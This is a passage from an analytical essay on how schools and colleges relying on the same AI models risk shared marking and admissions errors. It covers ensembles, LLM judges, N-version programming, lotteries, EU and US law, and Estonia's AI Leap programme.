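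The pymetrics data suggest another risk for admissions, because applicants often send the same essay to many colleges, just as job seekers carried the same game results from one employer to the next. If several colleges' AI markers give low scores to a student's writing style, she could do badly at all of them even though each college bought its own product.

### Is it wrong to reject the same person every time?

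In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns is foolish, but the people he rejects can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman are concerned about arbitrary rules that operate across a whole field. They imagine training data in which the few graduates of Williams College all happened to be terrible employees. If most employers used a model trained on those data, Williams graduates would lose access to much of the job market, even though rejecting them for that reason wouldn't help the employers.

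Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. An accurate rule has some justification, but it may not be enough if the exclusion is severe. In the abstract of a talk for MIT's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel wrote that people's mistakes tend to differ, whereas someone repeatedly judged by the same model "might be wrongly rejected again and again".

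Hedden and Raghavan reply that this worry overlooks competition for places. Once one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, so even firms that share a ranking don't all reject the same people. Separate rankings can also leave you without a job, if every firm ranks you second and each has a different favourite. The total number of people without jobs is the same either way.

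They also doubt that a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole racial or social group. It will do so if it ranks everyone in that group last. But if no available model is that biased, a shared one can't exclude the whole group, while separate rankings still could through an unlucky combination of choices. I think this is right about complete exclusion, but a shared model could still reduce a group's chances by a third at every college.

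In an unpublished paper that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel also argues that people whom a system shuts out can reasonably object to it if an easily adopted alternative would reduce exclusion and not just move it to other people. She counts human attention as part of what they have lost, because an algorithm that screens out the same CVs everywhere keeps some applicants from ever reaching a human reader. Hedden and Raghavan answer that being read by a person is worth little if you still don't get the job. They compare screening to a sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of the title when the season began.

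That answer is less convincing when the model makes the same mistake about the same person at every stage. A pupil whose essays a model consistently underrates might miss a place in the top set at 12, a scholarship at 16 and a university place at 18. The number of places at each stage is fixed, but her losses accumulate. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) addresses this kind of problem and argues that the urgent priority is to relieve severe bottlenecks in algorithmic decision-making.

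Hedden and Raghavan argue that, when decisions are repeated, a good algorithm would take new qualifications into account, and that accurate independent selectors would also tend to choose the same people year after year. Both points are fair when the model assesses merit correctly. But if it makes a persistent error about a pupil's writing style, better essays in the same style might keep getting low marks.

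An applicant who is turned away everywhere has a stronger complaint when other models are about as accurate as the one used. Creel and Hellman imagine ten well-qualified applicants and several equally accurate models, each of which wrongly rejects a different one of the ten. If every employer uses the model that rejects Juan, he is turned away everywhere, even though another model would have served the employers equally well. Using different models, or choosing among them at random, would spread the mistakes across applicants with little or no loss of accuracy.

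Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. If every college uses a model that underrates a certain kind of student, none of them admits such students, so none discovers that they would have done well. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information made better choices over time than firms that shared one equally good source. Firms that pooled all the separate information into one shared ranking did best. It is uncertain whether vendors could build such a ranking, because somebody would have to collect everything the separate selectors know.

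### England's grades in 2020

England's exam grades in 2020 are the closest school example, although they came from a statistical formula rather than an AI model. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to predict each pupil's grade and rank pupils in each subject.

For larger classes, the formula used the ranking but not the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get from the school's recent results and its current pupils' earlier exam results, then assigned those grades in rank order. If the formula allowed a school one A in chemistry, the pupil ranked second got a B, however good her work was. An outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results was therefore especially likely to get a lower grade than she deserved.

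When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the schools had predicted. Universities made their own admissions decisions but all relied on the same grades. A student whose grade fell too far could miss the conditions for both her first choice and her backup.

Not all of those lower grades were mistakes. Teachers' predictions were much higher than the previous year's results, so many pupils would have got lower grades than predicted in a real exam too. For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions because there were too few past results to rely on. Small classes were more common at private schools, so their pupils kept more of the generous grades.

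Universities also rely on shared grades in normal years, but an ordinary grade depends on what the pupil wrote, usually in several papers. If the grade looks wrong, she can ask for her work to be marked again. In 2020 there were no exam scripts to re-mark.

Four days after the results, the government abandoned the formula and gave pupils their schools' predicted grades wherever those were higher. Many more students then met the conditions of their offers than universities had planned for. Within a week of results day, the government had lifted its temporary cap on student numbers, so the number of places was no longer fixed. Some popular courses asked students to wait a year.

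## Does using several models at once prevent shared failures?

Using several models on one task and combining or comparing their answers prevents some shared failures. Such a group, called an ensemble, usually makes somewhat fewer mistakes than a typical member would alone, but the gain is much smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent, and the best single model often does just as well. A school could let the models vote, have one model check another's answers, send a teacher the cases where they disagree, or show the pupil several answers to compare.

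### What a vote corrects

Suppose three AI markers each decide whether a pupil's answer to a one-mark question is right, without seeing the others' decisions, and the software follows the majority. If each marker is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 2.7% of cases (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases.

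If the three markers are all right or all wrong together on 60% of answers and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong in 7.1% of cases (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8%). The vote then removes less than a third of one marker's mistakes, whereas independent markers would have removed nearly three-quarters. If the markers are all right or all wrong together on every answer, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single marker, and the school gains no accuracy by paying for three.

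The middle case's error correlation of 0.6 is realistic for leading models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 when GPT, Claude and Grok models judged which of two answers was better. On 400 comparisons, the average judge was right 92% of the time and the majority vote 93.3%. The majority would have been right about 98% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. On another 300 comparisons, where all three models were less accurate, the majority was right 68% of the time, less often than the average judge (71%).

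A vote can also overrule the best marker. Suppose one marker is wrong 5% of the time and the other two are each wrong 15% of the time. On 60% of answers, the two weaker markers are either both right or both wrong, and on the rest they err independently. They are then both wrong on 9.9% of answers, and they outvote the best marker whenever it is right on one of these. Using the best marker alone would roughly halve the school's mistakes.

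Something like this may have happened to the nine-model panel that Kohli tested. The panel scored 72.0% on one set of questions and its best member scored 71.8%, but the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points on a second set and 2.5 points on a third. Giving some models' votes more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to shared errors, even when the weighting method had access to the correct answers.

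Kohli notes that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, compared them with the average judge and not the best one. The comparison with the best judge matters if a school knows which model is best. If it doesn't, a panel at least protects it from choosing a bad one. The school also needs a rule for outages, because a vote that waits for all three models stops whenever one of them is down.

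### An earlier test, with 27 programs

Engineers have tried voting before, in a method from the 1970s called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority result. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

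Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million simulated cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. The actual number was 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed at once.

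Some shared faults came from the same gap in the students' reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Students from the two universities still made some of the same mistakes.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion was fairly modest, since they said that their result might not extend to other programs and that voting could still help, though less than the theory predicted.

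Their published counts suggest that voting would have helped a great deal. A program chosen at random failed in about 702 of the million cases. If three programs chosen at random had voted, at least two would have failed together in about 37 cases, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. The vote would therefore have failed far more often than the theory predicted, but only about one-nineteenth as often as a single program.

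AI markers are unlikely to gain as much, because their errors overlap more. When one of the students' programs failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case only about 2% of the time. For the AI markers that share 60% of their outcomes, the figure is 64%. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. If one AI model writes all the versions, they may share more faults than the students' programs did.

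### Committees that mark students' work

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to 771 physics exam questions from Durham University without seeing the solutions. They also treated the five models as a committee, whose mark was the average of the five. The table shows the typical gap between each marker's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available, and how closely each marker's ranking of the answers matched the human markers' ranking (1 is a perfect match).

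| Marker | Average error | Agreement on order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.202 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.218 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.226 | 0.646 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.226 | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.250 | 0.606 |
| Committee of all five | 0.216 | 0.696 |

On a five-mark question, the committee was typically wrong by about 1.1 marks and Claude by about 1.0. The committee was slightly better than Claude at ranking the answers, but the difference is too small to mean much. The committee beat the other four models on both measures, so a department using one of those would have gained a little by switching to the committee.

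The best model also changed with the questions. On 1,151 questions from GCSEs, A-levels and textbooks, again without solutions, Gemini did best with an error of 0.092, compared with 0.127 for the committee. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers used in all these tests, because the researchers had no suitable student scripts. Real students' mistakes may be harder or easier for a committee to judge.

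Averaging the marks from several models can't correct a mistake that all of them make. On 13 of the 1,151 questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the human markers gave zero. These were short calculations with a plausible but wrong result. One answer gave the force on the bottom of a swimming pool but left out the pressure of the air above the water. On nine other questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. In one case the official answer was 9.4 yards and the models rejected 9.361.

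The models also shared the mark scheme the researchers gave them. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong solutions, the committee's error rose to 0.316, more than twice its error with no solution. On five questions, every model gave zero to a fully correct answer because it didn't match the false solution. A sixth model given the same scheme would probably have done the same, so having a second person check the scheme would be better than adding another model.

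Committees help even less with marking essays if all their members are harsh. On 55 sets of short physics essays, the models' marks averaged about 14 points out of 100 below the human average. The committee's mark was typically 13.4 points from the human mark, compared with 9.6 for Grok alone. However, the human markers barely agreed with each other about which essays were better, so their marks were a weak standard for judging how the models ranked the essays.

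It may help to choose models with opposing biases that partly cancel out. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Weidmann and colleagues in which combining models in an ensemble wasn't enough by itself, but pairing two models with opposing biases improved the results. A school would need marks from human graders to find such a pair. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian exams, similarly recommends testing which ensemble works for each part of the mark scheme and leaving final decisions to people.

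Asking the same model several times is cheaper, but it can only reduce the randomness in that model's answers. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) marked 180 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course three times with a GPT model and three times with Grok, then averaged each model's three marks. Teaching assistants had given 29 of the reports a B or lower, and the researchers counted how many of those were in the lowest fifth of each AI ranking.

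The GPT model's separate runs found seven, eight and seven of the 29 weak reports, while their average found five. A random ranking would have found about six. Grok's average found seven, no more than any of its separate runs, although it did better than all of them when the researchers looked at the lowest 30% instead. Averaging a model's own runs therefore gave no consistent improvement, but Zhou and colleagues didn't average GPT's marks with Grok's.

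### A second model as a checker

A second model can check the tutor model's replies before the pupil sees them. If a reply fails the check, the tutor model drafts another or the software warns the pupil. The check is useful only if the second model detects mistakes that the tutor model doesn't.

*When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) compared pairs drawn from 12 models in four families. Models tended to accept wrong solutions when they checked their own work or that of a model from the same family. Even across families, a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own answers were more similar to those of the model it was checking. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in another family. The self-checking results fit GPT-5.2's failure to notice its own lapses as a tutor.

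A checker from a different company can still miss most of the first model's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a two-stage system in which a cheap decision model judged everything first and passed only its least confident judgements to a language model. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best confidence cut-off, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

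The main benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models. A school with a tight budget might reasonably use such a system, but the system would do little about errors that the first model makes confidently, because those never reach the second model. For arithmetic, ordinary calculator software may check answers better than another language model, since it doesn't learn from the same text.

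### Sending disagreements to a teacher

In one arrangement, two models mark each answer separately. If they agree, their mark stands. Otherwise, a teacher reads the answer and decides. Safety engineers use a similar idea. According to Knight and Leveson, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their results differed too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

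Suppose two markers, each wrong 10% of the time, mark 300 one-mark answers, and the teacher is always right. A single AI marker with no teacher would get 30 marks wrong.

| | Independent errors | One shared outcome on 60% of answers | Always one shared outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the teacher reads | 54 | About 22 | 0 |
| Wrong marks that remain | 3 | About 19 | 30 |

When the markers give the same result more often, the teacher has less work but more mistakes remain. A head of department who judged the system by its agreement rate would therefore prefer the version that misses the most mistakes. Trying to improve the instructions can have the same effect. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a mark scheme made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. With the clearer scheme, fewer cases would have gone to a teacher, but the marks would have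 been no more accurate.

Disagreements can also waste the teacher's time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined 25,600 answers that pairs of AI judges had rated while training another model. The researchers set aside about a quarter of the answers because the judges' ratings differed too much, and GPT-4o-mini, the more lenient judge, had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. A teacher who received all those answers would mostly be deciding how strict to be. It would be quicker to put the two markers on the same scale before comparing them.

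Using more models gives a teacher more disagreements to review. Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 questions. A teacher who settled every disagreement would have reviewed the other 681 and still missed 29 wrong answers on which the judges were unanimous.

AI markers may not reproduce disagreements among human examiners. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on marking legal answers, describes a Thai bar exam study in which three examiners disagreed on how to read the marking rules. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading. None gave the minority reading's score, though it was defensible. A candidate whose mark depended on that reading would have had little chance of having it reviewed.

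Schools can review more than the answers on which the models disagree. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) argues that a marking system should also flag uncertain or incomplete cases, and that the instructor should remain responsible for every grade. I would also review a small random sample of the answers on which the models agree, because the mistakes they share are among those answers.

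### Showing the learner several answers

A school can show pupils each model's answer instead of combining the answers. A pupil asks a question or shares a draft, two assistants respond side by side, and she decides what to use. This gives her more work, but it may keep a class from all adopting one assistant's ideas.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, by Kumar and colleagues, tested this with 247 paid online participants in the United States and Britain. Each wrote two short essays, with five minutes for each. Some had no AI, some had either ChatGPT or Claude, and some had both, with a different role for each assistant. On argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

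An AI model then extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar those points were across writers.

| Writers had | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

In an essay-writing experiment, using one assistant made people's ideas slightly more alike, but using two didn't. The essays improved by about the same amount either way. The difference in similarity between one assistant and two was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.065), so the experiment doesn't establish that the second assistant kept ideas from becoming more alike.

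Even if it did, the cause could be the roles rather than the models. The single assistant gave general advice, while the pair divided the job, and no group had one model playing both roles or two models playing the same role. Also, some writers in the single-assistant group used ChatGPT and others used Claude. In a school where everybody used the same model, ideas might converge more than they did here.

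More people felt overwhelmed or confused when they had two assistants, and one said that the suggestions popping up made them feel "less focused and less sure about my direction". Writers who found the pair distracting may have ignored more of the advice, which would also have kept their ideas different from one another's. They had only five minutes to write an essay and deal with both assistants, so students with a week might cope better.

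In a companion experiment on mathematics, an AI tutor helped participants learn, but adding two AI "classmates" who made typical mistakes did not clearly add to the benefit. Among 315 participants, those who had worked without AI later got about 42% of test questions right, compared with 59% for those who had worked with the tutor and 65% for those who had also had the classmates. The six-point difference between the last two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The tutor and the classmates all ran on GPT-5.2, so this was one model in several roles, which offers no protection against a fault in that model.

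### Can developers train models to fail separately?

One way to try to avoid shared mistakes is to buy models from several companies. Another is to train several models so that they don't all fail the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) is a mathematical study of what the second approach can achieve when all the models must learn from one set of data. It covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a college should admit an applicant.

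Suppose several colleges each use a model trained on the same records of past applicants, and every model wrongly rejects Maya. One possible reason is bad luck in training, which usually involves random choices such as the order of the training examples. One set of choices may produce a model that wrongly rejects Maya, even though most sets would not. In that case, the developer can retrain the model for each college with new random choices, which makes it unlikely that every version will reject her.

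Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on that risk for a type of training that is stable in a particular sense. Let q be the chance that a single training run misjudges Maya, which must be below one half. Let s measure instability, meaning how often the decision about her changes when the developer keeps the same random choices but uses a different sample of past applicants. For k separate runs on one sample:

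chance that all k models misjudge her ≤ (2q + √s)ᵏ

The limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √s of possible samples. If q is 5% and s is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, three runs all misjudge Maya at most 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model would all misjudge her whenever that model did, which is 5% of the time on average.

The other possible reason is that the data contain nobody like her. Suppose Maya has a foreign qualification that one applicant in 1,000 holds, and that people with it do well. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Every model trained on a sample without them lacks the evidence to distinguish her from weaker applicants, however many times the developer reruns the training. With 3,000 applicants, the chance of missing the group falls to 5%, and with 5,000 to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that,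 in the worst case, no method can avoid this need for more data.

The colleges could also divide their data so that each model learns from different applicants. Under idealised conditions, two models trained on separate halves can be less likely to fail the same person than one model trained on all the data and used twice. But each model may be less accurate, so an applicant who gets only one decision may be worse off. Dividing the data also doesn't help a group that is missing from all of it.

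Models built on the same foundation model share another source of error. Cohen and colleagues note that a shared pretrained component can make failures depend on each other even when developers adapt it separately. Most vendors could rerun only their own adaptation of the foundation model. If the foundation model had learned nothing about Maya's qualification, the new versions would still have to learn about it from the vendor's own data.

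## Should schools or vendors be required to use different models?

Schools and vendors probably shouldn't be required to use different models as a general rule. Two products can run on the same model, and two different models can share many of their errors, so a rule based on the number of vendors may prevent few shared mistakes. The case for narrower rules is stronger, especially rules that make vendors name the model behind a product and rules that give students a way to get a decision made without the model. No EU law limits how many schools may depend on one model, and there doesn't seem to be a US law that does.

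### Six forms a requirement could take

| Requirement | Who must act | Failure it addresses | How to comply without any effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two vendors per school system | Ministry or district | Outages and bad updates | Buy a second product that runs on the same model, or that nobody opens |
| A ceiling on one model's share | Regulator | A fault that reaches most schools at once | Count contracts instead of use |
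| Disclosure of the underlying model | Vendor | Hidden dependence on one model | List ten models the product "may" use |
| A right to a decision made another way | School or university | Repeated rejection, misread work | Have a person approve the AI's score |
| Local control of prompts and content | Vendor, then school or ministry | Narrow viewpoints, missing local detail | Leave every school on the default settings |
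| A lottery among near-equal candidates | Colleges and scholarship funds | The same people missing out everywhere | Let every selector use the result of one draw |

Capping the share of schools that use any one model would do more about outages than about mistakes. If 1,000 schools all use one model and a new rule caps each model's share at 50%, an outage at one provider can affect at most 500 schools, provided the two providers don't fail together. But if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, about what Hossain and colleagues found between capable models from different providers, the effective number of independent systems rises only from 1 to about 1.4. With four models at 25% each, it would be about 1.8, and adding more models could never raise it above 2.5.

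Disclosure is the least burdensome of the six, and a regulator can't enforce a ceiling without it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal, *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, would require vendors of high-risk systems to list their subprocessors, the companies that handle data on a vendor's behalf. Estonia's data protection authority, AKI (2026), advises schools to cover subprocessors in their contracts. A subprocessor list might show that a tutor with a local name relies on OpenAI, but not necessarily which model it uses or whether the vendor recently changed it.

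A right to a second decision helps even if every school uses the same model, but only if that decision is made independently. A teacher should reread and mark the essay before seeing the AI's mark, because otherwise she may simply agree with it. Families who know how to appeal will use the right more than others.

Local control can correct a model's omissions but can't repair the model itself. For example, Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the developers of Estonia's school app want a student in distress to see the local emergency number, 112, instead of the American 911. They also made the app reply in Estonian by default, but some students complained that this was confusing when they were learning a foreign language.

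### A shared model as a bottleneck

The main philosophical argument for variety comes from *Algorithmic Pluralism*, in which Jain and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. A university entrance exam that every applicant must pass is a more severe bottleneck than an optional interview at one college.

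Fishkin illustrates the problem with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors get all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Children of warriors win more often because they have better food and training. Even if the society removed this advantage by giving every child the same upbringing, a child who would have made an excellent scribe would still have no way to succeed, and a flaw in the contest would still affect everyone.

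Jain and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck can be severe enough to justify intervention even when it is legitimate, meaning that there are good reasons for how it allocates opportunities. An accurate admissions model could therefore still be a problem if every university used it.

They then ask which of five things should vary: the parts of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision-making process, the organisations that decide, or the range of people who get opportunities. They argue that only the last matters in itself. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. It has one decision-maker and one criterion, but people have many chances. By contrast, ten colleges using ten vendors offer no real variety if they all reject the same students.

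This is a strong objection to any rule that only counts vendors, and it comes from supporters of variety. The argument is weaker where the number of places is fixed, because different models then change who misses out but not how many, as Hedden and Raghavan point out. It also applies more to selection than to tutoring, because a tutor that explains fractions badly doesn't bar a pupil from anything, although she may do worse at the next exam.

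### Drawing lots between near-equal applicants

A selector can also vary its decisions without buying a second model. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness requires giving each a chance of getting it. Broome adds that a patient whose claim is only slightly weaker shouldn't lose all chance. He therefore favours a weighted lottery:

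chance of getting the next place = own claim / sum of all remaining claims

If three applicants for one scholarship have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a lottery weighted by those claims gives them chances of 45%, 40% and 15%. One objection is that people with very weak claims sometimes win. The philosopher Brad Hooker thought it would be very unfair if someone with a trivial need beat someone whose life was at stake. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

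If three scholarship funds each give awards to the top 100 students in the same ranking of 400, the same 100 students win all three awards and the other 300 win nothing. If each fund instead gives 50 awards to the top 50 students and holds its own lottery among the next 100 for the other 50 awards, a student in the lotteries has a one-in-eight chance of losing all three, so about 262 students win nothing. If the funds share one lottery, 300 students again win nothing.

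Assigning some places by lottery can cause only a small loss of accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When a model picked the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, it was right about 63% of the time. Drawing lots for half of those places reduced this by 0.8 percentage points. In separate simulations with three or more selectors, randomization that lowered expected success by 2% could reduce the share of people rejected by every selector by more than 20%.

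The loss is small partly because the model isn't very accurate, so its ranking is a poor guide to who is better near the cutoff. The researchers also tried holding a lottery only for the people about whom the model is least certain. They retrained the model 11 times on different samples, gave places to everyone chosen by all 11 versions, and held a weighted lottery among those chosen by only some. For one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places and reduced accuracy by just 0.2 points.

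A lottery won't help a student whom the model badly underrates, because she won't rank close enough to the cutoff to enter the draw. In the scholarship example, 250 of the 400 students rank too low for any draw. Lotteries are also wrong for marking. Jain and colleagues reject them for criminal trials because each defendant deserves to be judged on the facts of the case, not compared with others, and a pupil's exam answer likewise deserves to be judged on its own merits.

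### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing dependence on one model. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because harm to health, safety, rights or society can spread through products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models, partly based on how many businesses and people use them.

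A model's popularity can bring it under stricter rules, which require its provider to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The rules still allow every school in Europe to use the same model.

The EU AI Act lists four high-risk uses of AI in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. An AI system that marks essays would normally be covered, while a tutor that only answers questions might not be. The duties for these uses include risk management, accuracy and human oversight, and amendments in 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to each system separately, so ten universities could all buy the same compliant system.

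EU data protection law gives people some protection against important decisions made entirely by a machine, including in some cases a right to have a person intervene. This is the closest existing rule to a right to have a decision made another way. But it may not apply to a university if a member of staff has a real say in each decision, even if the same model influenced all of them.

Financial firms are subject to a law that deals with concentration directly, but schools have no equivalent. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to consider whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier, and it lets regulators supervise the suppliers that matter most to the sector.

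US rules require school districts to hold open competitions for larger purchases made with federal grants, but every district can choose the same winner. The rules also encourage public bodies to buy shared services together, which may increase concentration. Ohio required its districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026, but a policy can name a single product.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, most districts buy AI through processes designed for ordinary software. It proposes that states add contract clauses on audits, data security and leaving a vendor. These would make it easier to switch models, but the proposal doesn't cap any model's share, and a common checklist might lead districts to the same few products. Jain and colleagues suggest using competition law when direct competitors rely on one algorithm, and cite lawsuits over software that recommends apartment rents.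 That approach seems hard to apply to state schools that share an AI tutor.

### Estonia signed with two companies

Estonia negotiated with several AI companies for AI Leap, a national programme that began with upper secondary schools, but the programme's student app runs on one company's technology. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* named OpenAI and Anthropic as negotiating partners. AI Leap's *For whom and when* added Google and Microsoft, and said the programme would test Gemini and ChatGPT over the summer of 2025.

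By October 2025 the programme had signed agreements with OpenAI and Google, according to the minutes of an Estonian Academy of Sciences commission (Lehis and Vilo (2025), in *Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia tehisaru ja aju komisjoni koosoleku protokoll nr 3/2025*). Teachers got premium versions of both ChatGPT and Gemini (Apolitical, *AI Leap*), while the students' app uses ChatGPT Edu.

AI Leap's chief executive, Ivo Visak, published figures for May 2026 in a set of slides (Visak (2026)).

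| | Students' ChatGPT app | Teachers' ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a signed agreement | 130 | 154 |
| People invited | 19,674 | 5,174 |
| People who opened an account | 12,417 | 3,895 |
| Monthly users | 5,705 | 2,113 |

OpenAI's figure of over 20,000 Estonian students, from the same month, is therefore much closer to the number invited than to the number who used the app. Only 29% of invited students used it in a month.

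The slides mention learning apps from both ChatGPT and Gemini, but give usage figures only for ChatGPT. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports that in a spring survey of nearly 800 teachers, most used ChatGPT and a third also used Gemini. Estonia would satisfy a rule requiring two vendors, but it might break a 50% ceiling on actual use. Students don't necessarily get more variety by leaving the app, either. Some of the 182 who answered a survey said ordinary ChatGPT was better, which is also made by OpenAI.

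TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* summarises an independent study, led by University of Tartu researchers, that lists 12 risks, including some that come from depending on a foreign provider. The provider's app might convey values that conflict with Estonia's, the provider might raise its prices, or the service might fail. However, an app built with Estonia's own expertise and infrastructure might be lower in quality and less secure than a foreign one. A member of the Academy's commission had similarly reported that closed commercial models were considerably better than open ones, although the commission called for Estonia to be able to host models itself.

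### What variety costs

Adding a second model can reduce expected harm even if it fails more often than the first. Suppose 1,000 schools use a tutor that fails at every school using it in 2% of terms, and half of them switch to a tutor that fails in 4%. The average number of schools affected rises from 20 a term to 30. But if the two tutors fail independently and harm grows with the square of the number of schools affected in a term, expected harm falls from 20,000 units to 15,400. In this example, the switch reduces expected harm as long as the second tutor fails in less than about 5.8% of terms. If harm is instead proportional to the number of schools affected, switching to any weaker tutor increases it.

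Every extra product also needs training and a privacy review. In Estonia, AKI advises that a school generally needs a data-processing agreement with each provider that handles personal data on its behalf. Even one more agreement can take time, which may be why 154 schools had signed up for the teachers' tool but only 130 for the students' app, though the slides don't explain the gap.

Pupils in different schools may also get tutors of different quality. A contributor to the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht already complains that some schools have paid accounts while others haven't decided which tools they allow (*Õppejõu pilgu läbi*, 2026). A national programme doesn't remove such differences. Another contributor interviewed 33 students and teachers at five upper secondary schools and found a wide gap between the schools, with people at some of them not knowing how to create an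 account (*Tehisaru*, 2026).

The effect on bargaining power is less clear. A ministry that splits its order between two companies is a smaller customer to each, and thousands of American districts already negotiate separately with much better-informed vendors. But a ministry that can't leave its only supplier is also in a weak position. *Eesti haridussüsteem tehnoloogiliste ja juriidiliste muutuste tuules* (2025), a chapter of Estonia's human development report, describes this as vendor lock-in, where a supplier's closed technology makes leaving expensive. A second contract improves the ministry's position only if schools could realistically move to the other product.

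### The case for one national system

A country that uses one system can test it more thoroughly than any school could. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how the students' app should behave, such as helping students plan and asking them to explain their reasoning. About 900 students tried the app before its national release. The Estonian Language Institute also tests how well AI models handle the country's language and culture. A small country would struggle to do all this for five tutors, and schools that chose their own would probably do much less.

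When schools share one system, every pupil gets the same access and a correction reaches everyone. These are good reasons to share a tutor, particularly when a teacher can correct its mistakes, but weaker reasons to share a model that decides who gets into university. An applicant rejected by mistake may have no teacher to notice and no other way to get in.

But thorough testing finds only the faults that testers look for, and a national system can leave no comparison group. According to Lehis and Vilo, the researcher Jaan Aru told the Academy's commission that an ideal study would randomly assign schools to use the app or go without it. Political and ethical objections ruled this out. Apolitical later described the study as a randomised trial, so the researchers may have randomised something other than whole schools.

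A ministry could keep most of the advantages of one system while running a second tutor in a small share of its schools. In Estonia, 15 of the 154 upper secondary schools might be enough. The ministry would test both tutors against the same criteria. If pupils elsewhere started making an unusual mistake, it could compare them with pupils in the 15 schools. Some teachers would also already know the alternative if the main provider raised its prices. The 15 schools might get a slightly worse tutor, so it would be fairer to ask for volunteers or rotate the schools each year.

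## How can failures be found across many schools and firms?

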